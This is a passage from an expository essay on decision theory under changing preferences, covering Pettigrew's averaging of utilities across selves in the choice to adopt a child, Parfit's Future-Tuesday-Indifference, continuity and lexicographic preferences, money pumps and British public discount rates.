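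### When giving up a goal serves it

Even before the change, someone who judges by his present utility function will not always prefer to keep it. Suppose the Tsar's police watch everyone who is due to inherit land. They confiscate the estates of nine in ten socialists but leave moderates alone, and nobody can fool them by pretending to be a moderate. The nobleman could spend a year with moderate friends who he is sure would sincerely convert him. As a moderate, he would give the peasants half the land.

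At 25, the nobleman assigns a utility of 0.6 to the peasants getting half the land and 1 to their getting all of it. He assigns 0 to confiscation, because it is as bad for the peasants as his keeping everything.

- If he stays a socialist, his expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.
- If he becomes a moderate, it is 0.6.

This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment does not respond to the agent's changes to itself. The police break this assumption because they respond to what he wants as well as to what he does. A realistic agent in his position would accept the conversion, and he should too, according to his current utility function, even though he would lose that function by converting.

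## Deciding whether to become a parent: combining utilities from different times

When the nobleman considers becoming a moderate, he judges the conversion entirely by the utilities he has at 25. Someone deciding whether to become a parent may doubt that she should rely so heavily on her present utilities. Suppose a woman has a close group of friends and spends much of her free time helping to run an evening club for disabled adults. She prefers this life to a parent's, but she knows that if she adopted a child, she would come to love the child so much that she would prefer being a parent.

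*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Richard Pettigrew, 2021) contrasts the choice to become a parent with temptation. A parent's new preferences last, unlike a brief wish for a third bottle of wine, and they are not obviously worse than the old ones.

### Paul's two challenges

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such choices are a problem for expected-utility theory. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains that Paul had two kinds of change in mind. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have known this beforehand, as when she tastes a durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central to who she is, such as her values. Becoming a parent can be both.

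The epistemic change means that the woman can't tell in advance how much she would value being a parent. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew suggests treating her utility as one more uncertain fact. If 70 per cent of people like her value parenthood highly, she can assign a probability of 0.7 to valuing it highly herself.

The personal change would be a problem even if she knew exactly what parenthood was like. She would still have one utility function now and another later and, as with the nobleman, the axioms do not determine which she should use.

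### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

One response is to deny that her utilities really change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, accepts this response for simple pleasures. If he likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, he wants the same thing all week, to enjoy his ice cream. Becker and Murphy treated smoking similarly.

It is harder to find something that the woman wants equally before and after adopting. The best candidate, Pettigrew thinks, is getting whatever she prefers at the time. She would then judge each moment of a history by the preferences she has at that moment, and add up the results. This rule gives her a fixed ranking of histories, like that of the hedonistic agent in the previous section, but Pettigrew has two objections to it:

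- It ignores wishes that come true too late. A novelist wants to have finished her book for as long as she is writing it, but knows she will stop caring about it once it is done. At no moment does she get what she wants at that moment, so the rule gives her no credit for finishing. Yet it does not seem irrational for her to work towards something she values.
- It makes changing one's values too easy. The woman would have to accept any transformation, however radical, that left her slightly more satisfied by her new standards. Her attachment to her present values would give her no reason to resist.

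Another solution, close to one Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed, is for the woman to ask which preferences she would prefer to have. This works for a man who takes everything seriously but would like to value frivolity a little more. But Pettigrew points out that these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones. The woman may be glad now that she puts her friends first, and later be glad that she puts her child first. A third level of preferences could raise the same problem. Even if her second-order preferences stayed constant, Pettigrew sees no reason to give them priority. If she prefers one thing but would like to prefer another, she can remove the conflict by changing either attitude.

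Her values might also change because she changes her mind about what is really valuable. On this view, there is one correct utility function, and a person's own utilities are her best estimates of it. Suppose a 20-year-old thinks a career in the army is equally likely to have a true value of 9 or 1, so her utility for it is 5. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 per cent sure of one value or the other, so her utility will be either 8.2 or 1.8. She considers these equally likely, and their average is still 5. Her present estimate takes account of what she expects to learn, so she has no conflict to resolve.

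The woman considering adoption knows in which direction her utilities will change. If there is a single correct utility function, she only has to decide how far to trust her later opinion about it, as she would with anyone else's. Pettigrew rejects this view because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that the end of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but the view also requires a fact about whether particle physics is a better career than playing in a band, and exactly how much better.

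Anyone who thinks utilities only represent preferences can reply more simply that the woman's present ranking of histories already reflects how much she cares about her later wishes, so she can use that ranking to maximize expected utility without combining utilities from different times. Pettigrew disagrees because he takes utilities to measure the strength of desires. He asks how the utilities she should use to make decisions should depend on her local utilities, which measure how much she values outcomes at a given time. The axioms do not cover this question. Someone who rejects his view of utility could still use his answer as advice on forming the ranking that the axioms apply to.

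### Averaging over a life

Pettigrew treats a person's selves at different times like the members of a group who have to make a decision together. The utility of a history h is a weighted average:

U(h) = w₁·u₁(h) + w₂·u₂(h) + … + wₙ·uₙ(h)

Here uᵢ is the utility function she has at time i if h happens, and the weights sum to 1. She chooses the option with the highest expected value of U.

She calculates this expected value using her present probabilities. At every age she is trying to believe what is true, so her present beliefs can take account of what she knows about her past and future ones. Her utilities at different ages have no such common goal. Pettigrew argues that if she decided by her present utilities alone, she would be unfair to her other selves, just as someone deciding for a group would be unfair if he ignored what the other members valued.

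Pettigrew argues for a weighted average because, for any other compromise, some alternative is closer to everyone's utilities by the ordinary geometric measure of distance. Suppose three people give a trip to the cinema and a game of darts the utilities (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). The group has no reason to settle on (6, 1), because (6, 4) is closer to all three.

The following table applies the numbers from Pettigrew's example of a career choice to adoption.

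| | Her utility now | Her later utility if she adopts | Her later utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Not adopting | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Only the utilities she has in a given history count towards its value. If she does not adopt, she values her life at 5 both now and later, so the average is 5 whatever the weights. If she adopts, she values this at 3 now and 10 later. When her present utility has weight w and her later one 1 − w, the average is

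3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w

She should therefore adopt if w is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights, adopting is worth 6.5. With a weight of 0.8 on the present, it is worth only 4.4, and she should not adopt.

She can account for uncertainty in the usual way. Suppose she is only 70 per cent sure that becoming a parent would change her like this, and thinks she would otherwise still value it at 3. With equal weights, adopting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.45, which is still more than 5.

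The weights also determine whether her ranking of histories changes. With equal weights, adopting is worth 6.5 and not adopting 5, both now and once she is a parent, so the utilities she uses to make decisions stay fixed even though her local utilities change. If she instead always gives her current local utilities a weight of 0.8, adopting is worth 4.4 to her now but 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6 once she is a parent, and her ranking reverses. Someone could exploit this reversal, as the lawyer exploited the nobleman's, but Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational.

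### When a change of scale changes the answer

Rescaling doesn't change her choice when she uses one utility function, as with the traveller's three cities, but it can when she averages several. The next table weights present and future utilities equally and rescales only the parent's utilities.

| Parent's utilities for adopting and not adopting | Average for adopting | Average for not adopting |
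|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 5 and 0.5 (halved) | 4 | 5 |
| 6 and −3 (reduced by 4) | 4.5 | 5 |

She should adopt according to the first row but not the other two. Yet all three rows describe a parent with the same preferences among all lotteries. The rescaling is consistent with the axioms because they constrain only those preferences. No choice the parent makes between lotteries can therefore show which row is correct.

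Subtracting 4 from the parent's utilities lowers only the value of adopting, because the woman becomes this parent only if she adopts. Her utilities at different times therefore need a common zero as well as a common unit. In a group whose members stay the same whatever it decides, subtracting 4 from one member's utilities would lower every option equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

The simplest way to provide both is to set her worst outcome to 0 and her best to 1 at every time. If adopting and not adopting are the only outcomes, their averages are then 1 − w and 1, so she should never adopt if her present utility has any weight. Pettigrew objects that this method makes utilities depend on what a person imagines. Someone who thinks up an even worse outcome would raise his utility for everything above it, such as a lemon ice cream.

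The economist John Harsanyi relied on empathy instead. The woman would have to judge whether being her present self and losing her job is worse than being the parent she would become and seeing her child lose a job. If Paul is right, she cannot imagine a parent's point of view well enough to do this.

Jacob Ross, writing about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, suggested looking for two outcomes that each have the same value under both theories. Perhaps the woman likes chocolate ice cream a little more than vanilla, and adopting would not change this. But a complete outcome also includes whether she is a parent, and becoming a parent changes how much she values being one. At most, the difference in utility between chocolate and vanilla, with everything else equal, stays the same. As Pettigrew points out, this gives her utilities before and after adopting a common unit but no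 common zero.

His own method compares changes over time with differences at a single time. Suppose the woman now values a large grant for her club at 12, her ordinary life at 5 and a year of serious illness at 1. As a parent, she might make two judgments:

1. Parenthood has gained as much value for her as the grant used to have over her ordinary life. This is a gain of 7, so its utility is now 3 + 7 = 10.
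2. A childless life has lost as much value as separated her ordinary life from the illness. This is a loss of 4, so its utility is now 5 − 4 = 1.

Together, the two judgments fix the unit and the zero. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons, because they don't have to sense the absolute strength of any desire. But the comparisons go beyond preferences among lotteries, so they have no meaning for someone who thinks utilities only represent those preferences. The woman also needs the answers before she becomes a parent. She could ask adoptive parents how much their values changed, but she would then depend on their memories of what they used to want.

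### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew holds that rationality requires only that the weights sum to 1. Even with a common scale, then, the woman can justify either choice by picking a weight above or below 5/7. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the theory therefore offers little practical help.

In an example Burri discusses, Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He would like to, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable, though not rationally required, to give more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values, an idea he takes from Parfit. Fernando should therefore follow his present wishes and give to charity.

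Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer the charity when she retires. The same advice favors the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her retired self, because its values are morally better. Pettigrew can add this consideration to his theory without contradiction, but he could add many others too, so Burri finds the theory's guidance limited. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

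Weighting by similarity has drawbacks for the woman as well. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew finds this weighting attractive when someone on the left is deciding how to vote and may one day be on the right. But he thinks something has gone wrong if a person decides against adopting merely because her values as a parent would be so different from her present ones. If the new values would be just as acceptable, this looks like prejudice in favor of whatever she happens to want now.

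Giving nearly all the weight to future utilities can be worse. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. She now strongly prefers to wait, but if she conceives at once, she will most likely love that particular child so much that she will prefer having it to having any other. Counting only her later utilities could therefore favor conceiving now. Her present utilities give her a reason to wait, and she also has moral reasons not to expose a child to the disease, which do not depend on her utilities.

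### Selves that may never exist and selves in the past

Some choices lead to regret whatever one does. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a person who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that what is prudent for her depends on how she would feel about each life while leading it, not on how she would feel about a life she never led.

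Suppose that if she married, she would value marriage at 4 and single life at 6, while if she stayed single, she would value single life at 3 and marriage at 7. On a simple reading of Bykvist's principle, she should compare the value she would give marriage if married (4) with the value she would give single life if single (3). She should therefore marry, although she will wish she had stayed single. Like Pettigrew's average, this comparison requires a common scale.

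Pettigrew's average also leaves out future selves that would never exist. In the adoption example, the woman would value a childless life at only 1 if she became a parent, but the average excludes this value. If she gave equal weight to her present self and both possible later selves, the value of not adopting would fall from 5 to (5 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 3.67. A life she was content with throughout would then count as worse because a parent she never became would have disliked it.

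The two approaches may differ on whether to count her present utilities. Pettigrew counts her present utility of 3 for adopting, because she has it whichever option she chooses. Someone who counts only how she feels about being a parent while she is one would leave it out. She should then adopt, because adopting has a utility of 10 and not adopting has a utility of 5.

A person's past selves have also existed whatever she does next. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It would be odd for her to join the band merely because she used to want to. According to Burri, Pettigrew gives weight to past values that differ from present ones if the person now justly benefits from her past self's sacrifices.

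This condition could affect the choice to adopt. Suppose the woman longed for children at age 20 and went without many things to save for a family, and that she now lives comfortably on the savings. At that age, she assigned adopting a utility of 9 and not adopting a utility of 2. If we ignore her past utilities and give her present ones a weight of 0.8, she should not adopt, by 5 to 4.4. If we give her past utilities a weight of 0.2, her present ones 0.6 and her later ones 0.2, she should adopt, by 5.6 to 4.4. The averaging formula cannot settle the moral question of whether she owes her younger self this much.

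### Risks that are part of an experience

Pettigrew measures how much someone values an outcome with the von Neumann-Morgenstern method, which compares a guarantee of that outcome with gambles. This is the method that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4. Randell argues that it fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers may value reaching the summit of Everest partly because they might not have reached it, so if they imagine reaching it for sure, they are judging a different experience.

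She thinks many transformative experiences are like this. For example, a new teacher risks becoming as pessimistic about her students as her colleagues are. If she keeps caring about her students, she can be proud of that, and she would have less to be proud of without the risk.

One reply is to include the risk in the outcome, as in "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell answers that the method still makes success certain, and that the description brings back the value of risk, although in the theory chances matter only as a way of getting outcomes. The description makes sense for a climber who reached the summit yesterday, because she faced real danger on the way. But the method requires her to imagine being offered this outcome for sure in advance, and if she knows she will succeed, the climb is no longer a gamble.

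Another reply is to rely on the utilities of people who have already had the experience. Randell points out that these people also need a way to assign numbers to the experience, and they cannot use the disputed method. Lara Buchak's theory represents attitudes to risk with a separate function, but Randell doubts that it would help, because it too measures the value of outcomes apart from their risks.

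Pettigrew regards the von Neumann-Morgenstern method as a way of measuring utility that can sometimes fail, not as a definition of utility. The woman may therefore have a definite utility for parenthood even if the method cannot measure it. But she needs numbers to calculate an average, so she would have to find them some other way. The difficulty varies from choice to choice. Randell accepts that marrying a partner of many years may involve little risk, and that danger to one's child only makes parenthood worse.

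### How preferences change

To use Pettigrew's average, the woman also has to predict what she will want. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preference changes explained by new information, like those in Strack and Taubinsky's model, from fundamental changes, which do not come from learning more about something a person already wants. They treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, whereas many economists use the word only to describe behavior.

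Some models of preference change describe what causes it, while others only restrict the form it can take. The axioms impose some restrictions. Suppose a listener prefers David Bowie to Britney Spears and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees, and then comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, she must also change at least one of her other preferences, or her ranking will violate transitivity. Noticing a possible violation can also cause a change. A reader who notices that she prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe may come to prefer Melville to Goethe.

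Strohmaier and Messerli also discuss the reason-based theory of Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which a person's preferences depend on which features of her options motivate her. If F(x) is the set of features of option x and M is the set of features that motivate her, she prefers x to y if and only if

F(x) ∩ M ranks above F(y) ∩ M

where the ranking of sets of features never changes. Her preferences change only when M does.

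Suppose adopting would bring the woman closeness to a child, and not adopting would leave her more time for friends. Her fixed ranking puts closeness to a child first, time for friends second, and having neither last. At first only time for friends motivates her, so nothing about adopting attracts her and she prefers her present life. Once closeness to a child motivates her too, she prefers being a parent.

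The theory rules out some changes. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, someone who stops caring that philosophy is intellectual might come to prefer carpentry as a career, but probably not mathematical logic. They note that the theory does not cover people who start with no preference between two options and then form one. The theory's fixed ranking is over sets of features, so it does not give the woman a fixed utility function over histories. Her ranking of a life with a child and a life without one still reverses when M changes.

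## Pain on a future Tuesday: preferences that jump at a date

A new parent's values may take months to change, but some preferences change from one minute to the next. Suppose a lawyer has to get documents to a court that accepts them until noon. The parcel has a utility of 1 for her if it arrives by noon and 0 if it arrives later. One courier has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time and another has a 0.6 chance, so their expected utilities are

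0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

She should choose the more reliable courier. If a unit of utility is worth $100 to her, she should pay up to $30 extra to hire him. Expected utility works here as it does for any other lottery, despite the jump at noon.

The average arrival time doesn't matter. Suppose the reliable courier arrives at 11:50 when on time and at 12:10 when late, and the other arrives at either 9:00 or 1:00. The other courier arrives at 10:36 on average, more than an hour before the reliable one, but he is still the worse choice.

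*Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) uses the term "time lottery" for a fixed prize that comes at a random date, such as the price a manufacturer gets when a product sells. An exponential discounter always prefers a random date to a sure one with the same average delay. If each hour of waiting halves the value of a prize, a sure wait of two hours leaves 0.25 of its value, while an even chance of one hour or three leaves an average of (0.5 + 0.125)/2, or about 0.31. The lawyer's attitude to such risks depends on where the deadline falls. She prefers a sure arrival at 11:00 to an even chance of 9:00 or 1:00, but she prefers an even chance of 11:00 or 3:00 to a sure arrival at 1:00.

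### Four kinds of jump

People may call preferences "discontinuous" for four different reasons, and expected-utility theory forbids only one of them.

| What jumps | Example | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, as a probability changes | Someone refuses even the smallest chance of death for a modest gain | Yes, by the continuity axiom |
| Utility, as a quantity changes | A traveler needs $50 for a ticket and has no other use for money, so $49.99 is worthless to her | No |
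| Utility, as a date changes | The parcel loses all its value at noon | No |
| The ranking itself, as time passes | The nobleman goes to bed a socialist and wakes up a conservative | No |

The axioms don't depend on which outcomes are close together in time or quantity. Arrival at noon and arrival a minute later are two different outcomes, and their utilities may differ as much as those of Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose the lawyer could email the court a summary, which has a utility of 0.75 for her. No arrival time makes the parcel as good as the summary, because its utility is always either 1 or 0. But a lottery with a 0.75 chance of arrival by noon is as good as the summary, so her preferences satisfy the continuity axiom.

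A jump in utility at a particular quantity can block a money pump. If the traveler has exactly $50, she won't pay a cent for a better seat, so a dealer can't charge her for going round a cycle of seats. As fbacus pointed out, money pumps assume that people still prefer an option after it has become slightly worse, and the traveler violates this assumption. For people who care only about things that come in whole units, Gustafsson suggests in *Money-Pump Arguments* replacing the payment with a small chance of a loss. The dealer then has only a chance of profit, but still risks nothing.

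The axioms do not connect rankings at different times, so they allow the ranking itself to change suddenly or gradually. Even a gradual change can reverse a preference. If the nobleman's utilities moved at a steady rate from their values at 25 to their values at 40, he would start to prefer keeping the land to giving it away when he was 32 and a half, halfway through the change.

### Continuity in delay

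Theories of discounting often add a condition that does exclude deadlines. In *Time Preference*, Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) derived exponential discounting from conditions on how an agent ranks dated payments. One of these conditions, also called continuity, says that for any dated payment, the set of options at least as good as it and the set of options no better than it are both closed (Manzini and Mariotti 2007, *Choice Over Time*). A set is closed if, when a sequence of options in the set approaches a limit, the limit is also in the set.

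The lawyer's preferences violate this condition. Arrivals at 12:10, 12:01 and one second past noon are all no better for her than an arrival at 1:00. These times approach noon, yet an arrival at noon is better than one at 1:00. Her preferences would still violate the condition if noon itself were too late but any earlier time were early enough. Arrivals at 11:50, 11:59 and so on would then all be as good as an arrival at 9:00, but an arrival at noon would not.

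She also violates their impatience condition, which requires that sooner is always better, because she does not care whether the parcel comes at 9:00 or 11:00. But if she gained a little from every minute saved, both before and after noon, she would satisfy impatience and still violate continuity.

According to Manzini and Mariotti, four conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, a preference for larger payments, impatience and continuity) guarantee a utility function that depends on the payment and its date. If time is continuous, the function is continuous too. Adding stationarity gives exponential discounting. Fishburn and Rubinstein also considered a weaker condition, Thomsen separability, which requires that if x at date t is exactly as good as y at date s, and y at date r is exactly as good as z at date t, then x at date r is exactly as good as z at date s. If Thomsen separability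 replaces stationarity, the utility of a dated payment is D(t) · u(x), where the discount function D may take many forms but cannot jump.

*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) assumes discount functions of this kind, which fall continuously from 1 towards 0. When time is continuous, this assumption excludes beta-delta discounting, where the weight drops to β immediately after the present. When payments can come only at weekly intervals, as in Halevy's experiment, continuity does not restrict how the weights change from one week to the next, because different dates are always at least a week apart.

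Manzini and Mariotti describe continuity as a standard technical axiom, but completeness and transitivity as properties of rationality. The distinction seems right, since the lawyer has a good reason to care about noon. Continuity is still a common assumption in recent work. For example, *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) assumes it for dated payments in continuous time.

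Uncertainty can also smooth out a jump. Suppose a courier's journey takes between 30 and 90 minutes, with every duration in that range equally likely. If he leaves at 10:30, he is sure to arrive by noon. If he leaves at 10:45, his chance is 0.75, at 11:00 it is 0.5, and at 11:30 it is zero. The lawyer's expected utility therefore falls gradually as the courier's departure gets later, although the value of the parcel falls all at once at noon.

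### A jump that moves with the calendar

The lawyer's deadline is noon whether she thinks about it at 9:00 or at 11:00, so her ranking of arrival times never changes. When the jump comes at a fixed delay from the present, rankings can change as time passes. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because the three weeks count as only one and a half weeks. Two months later, both ordeals are less than a year away, and he prefers the shorter one.

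Parfit's best-known example of this kind is a man with what he calls Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pleasure or pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. If e is the day on which he evaluates his options and p is the day of the pain, the pain has the weight

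w(e, p) = 0 if p is a Tuesday later than e
w(e, p) = 1 if p is e itself or any other later day

On each day he prefers the option with the least expected pain, after weighting. The table gives his weights on three successive days.

| Day of evaluation | Pain this Tuesday | Pain this Wednesday | Pain next Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wednesday | – | 1 | 0 |

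Suppose he needs an operation that would cause 10 units of pain if he has it on Tuesday or 1 unit if he has it on Wednesday. On Monday he counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and the Wednesday pain as 1, so he prefers Tuesday. At midnight he starts to count the Tuesday pain as 10, so he prefers Wednesday. The same reversal happens every week. His ranking on each day satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but the two rankings differ.

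This can cost him money. Suppose a unit of pain that he cares about is as bad for him as losing $10, and his operation is scheduled for Wednesday. On Monday he pays the clinic $5 to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays another $5 to move it back, and would have paid up to $90. He has the operation on Wednesday, as first scheduled, and has $10 less.

With foresight, he would pay only for a change that he can't reverse, and would then have the more painful operation. If the clinic also lets him postpone the operation by a week, he may never have it, because every Tuesday an operation on the following Tuesday counts as 0 and seems better to him than one today or tomorrow. As with the nobleman, the losses alone do not show that either ranking is irrational.

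Consider a man who never minds pain on a Tuesday, even while he feels it. His weights depend only on the day of the pain, with 0 for every Tuesday and 1 for every other day. He too would pay $5 on Monday to move his operation to Tuesday, but on Tuesday he is still glad that he did. Like the woman who counts December payments double, he violates stationarity but is time consistent, and one utility function over histories represents his preferences throughout his life.

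### Whether the indifference is irrational in itself

Parfit's objection to his imaginary man is that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one to suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. He prefers agony to mild pain simply because the agony will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit thinks is no reason. The objection does not depend on the man being inconsistent or losing money.

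Followers of David Hume hold that a desire can be called irrational only if it rests on a mistake in belief or reasoning. Parfit agrees with them about simple likes and dislikes, so he thinks it isn't irrational to love cold showers or hate the sound of squeaking chalk. But he thinks desires about which pains to undergo can be irrational even without such a mistake. A person may have a reason to choose the worse of two pains, such as doing penance or becoming tougher, but the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference has none.

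Parfit describes the fault more generally as caring less about something because it falls beyond an arbitrary line. He compares the man to someone who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Many people care more about their neighbors than strangers, and more about the near future than the distant future. Parfit thinks a bias that grows with distance may be defensible, but he can't see why pain in 53 weeks should matter half as much as pain in 52 weeks.

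A sharp line isn't always arbitrary, because the lawyer's parcel really does become useless at noon. Removing the jump wouldn't help much either. If a man's concern fell smoothly by half between the 52nd and 53rd weeks, it would vary continuously with delay, but he would be just as unable to explain why that week mattered. Parfit's objection is therefore better understood as a demand for a reason than for continuity.

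Such a demand goes beyond the axioms, but it can affect how they apply under Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart. If Parfit is right, equally bad pains on Tuesday and Wednesday may count as one outcome, other things being equal, and nobody can coherently prefer an outcome to itself. Otherwise, they may be different outcomes, in which case the man who never minds Tuesday pain is coherent.

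### Street's defence

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the indifference in a 2009 article, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguished two versions of the example. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier selves plan for the Tuesday self to suffer, and the Tuesday self tries to undo their plans. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week, so we may be reacting to how the other selves treat the Tuesday self rather than to any irrationality.

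In the other version, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street argued that if we imagine him in detail, he doesn't seem so irrational. She called him Indy and supposed that some strange evolutionary history had given him a weekly cycle in which he feels detached from his pain on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might stay calm while walking on hot coals. He doesn't really suffer from the pain, so he has little reason to fear it in advance.

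The blog post objects that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. His pain on Tuesdays is a different experience from his pain on other days, and he may simply prefer the one that makes him suffer less.

To separate the two explanations, the post describes a machine that can produce the full experience of suffering, if necessary by making Indy believe that it is Wednesday. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday (say, 10 units) and moderate suffering on Wednesday (say, 5 units). If he gives all suffering equal weight, he chooses Wednesday, which means he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he gives suffering on Tuesdays no weight, he chooses Tuesday, and his earlier calm no longer makes this choice look sensible.

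The post's argument works well against the claim that Indy's calm makes Future-Tuesday-Indifference reasonable. It is less effective at showing that someone who chooses intense suffering on Tuesday is irrational, because there it relies on intuition, as Parfit largely does. A follower of Hume could find the choice bizarre and still deny that it breaks any rule of reason. Street's defence of Indy also doesn't apply to the man Parfit described, who minds the pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes.

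### When one good always comes first

Neither version of the Tuesday man violates the continuity axiom, because pain with a weight of 0 doesn't count. A man with slightly different preferences would violate it if he cared about future Tuesdays only to break ties, preferring less pain on Tuesdays when his expected pain on other days is the same. He would then prefer no pain to agony on Tuesday, and agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday. The axiom requires some lottery between no pain and mild pain on Wednesday to be exactly as good as agony on Tuesday. But any such lottery carries some chance of pain on Wednesday, so he would always prefer the agony.

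*Money-Pump Arguments* has a less exotic example. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. No utility function can represent this through expected utility. Suppose a gamble gives her a chance q of death and otherwise two bars. Its expected utility is higher than that of one bar whenever

q < (u(two bars) − u(one bar)) / (u(two bars) − u(death))

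The right-hand side is always positive, so some risk is small enough to be worth taking. If two bars have a utility of 2, one bar has 1 and death has −1,000,000, she should accept any risk below about one in a million. Making death worse lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. Giving death a utility of minus infinity doesn't work either. Every lottery with some chance of death would then be equally bad, but she surely prefers a 1 per cent chance of death to a 99 per cent chance.

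Even if we give up expected utility, no assignment of single real numbers to lotteries can represent her ranking, if she always puts her chance of survival first and uses candy only to break ties:

1. For each chance of survival p above zero, she prefers surviving with two bars to surviving with one. The two lotteries therefore need different numbers, with a gap between them.
2. If p is even slightly higher, she prefers the lottery with one bar to any lottery with a lower chance of survival. The gaps for different values of p therefore cannot overlap.
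3. Every gap contains a fraction of whole numbers, and since the gaps do not overlap, each needs a different one.
4. There are more possible values of p than there are such fractions, so this is impossible.

An ordered list of utilities can represent her ranking. It gives each lottery two numbers, her chance of survival and the expected number of candy bars she lives to eat:

U(L) = (chance of survival, expected number of bars)

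She compares the first numbers, and looks at the second only if the first are equal. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. One bar for sure has the list (1, 1). Two bars with a one-in-a-billion risk of death have the list (0.999999999, 1.999999998), which is worse because its first number is lower. Her preferences satisfy independence, since mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third shrinks the differences in both numbers by the same proportion, so she still prefers the same one.

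The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that lists of this kind can represent any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies a suitably strong form of independence. If there are finitely many outcomes, the list is finite. The continuity axiom guarantees that a single number can replace the list, but much of the theory holds without it because each entry is still an expected utility.

### Paying to avoid a tiny risk

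Gustafsson's argument for continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* starts from the other three axioms, which leave only two ways to violate continuity. A "lexi-pessimist", like the woman with the candy bars, refuses any chance of the worst outcome, however small. A "lexi-optimist" would give up a good outcome for any chance of the best one, as someone might give up a comfortable life for the slightest chance of living forever.

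Suppose the woman has two candy bars and a one-in-a-billion risk of sudden death. A dealer offers to remove the risk for half a bar. She accepts, because one and a half bars without the risk are better for her than two bars with it. She would give up the same half bar if the risk were one in a trillion, or even smaller. The dealer therefore gets half a bar while almost certainly giving her nothing that makes a difference. A lexi-optimist would likewise give up a fixed amount for a vanishingly small chance of the best outcome.

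Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument, because the woman gets a slightly better chance of survival for her half bar. He has to assume that rational people don't make a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small change in their chances. He finds this compelling, but perhaps less so than the principle that rational people don't pay for what they could keep for free. No ordinary money pump could replace this argument, because one lexicographic rule, stochastic leximin, satisfies the other three axioms, and nobody can lead a person who follows it into a sure loss. The rule compares lotteries first by their chances of the worst outcome, then by their chances of the next worst, and so on.

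She might reply that death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar, so any reduction in the risk is worth giving up half a bar. Gustafsson answers that she should then be willing to give up any finite amount for the smallest reduction, which seems fanatical. But he concedes that an infinite difference may justify this. His argument is therefore compelling only for people who have no infinite differences in their preferences, or only irrational ones.

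## Public discount rates when the decision makers change

Parfit's man cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so his concern drops at a fixed delay from the present. British government officials compare costs and benefits at different dates using a schedule of discount rates that also changes at fixed delays, of 30 and 75 years. Only the rate jumps at these points, so the weight of a benefit still falls gradually with its delay. But the dates at which the rate changes move forward with every new decision, and the officials who apply the schedule in 2050 will be different people with different tastes.

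### The rates in force

*Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) gives the British rates as 3.5 per cent a year for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays of 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent beyond that. To value a benefit 40 years away, an official discounts it at 3.5 per cent for 30 years and at 3 per cent for the other ten. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the same 3.5 per cent rate, after inflation, for short-term proposals.

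*Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* explains how the government arrives at this figure:

r = p + L + μ · g = 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%

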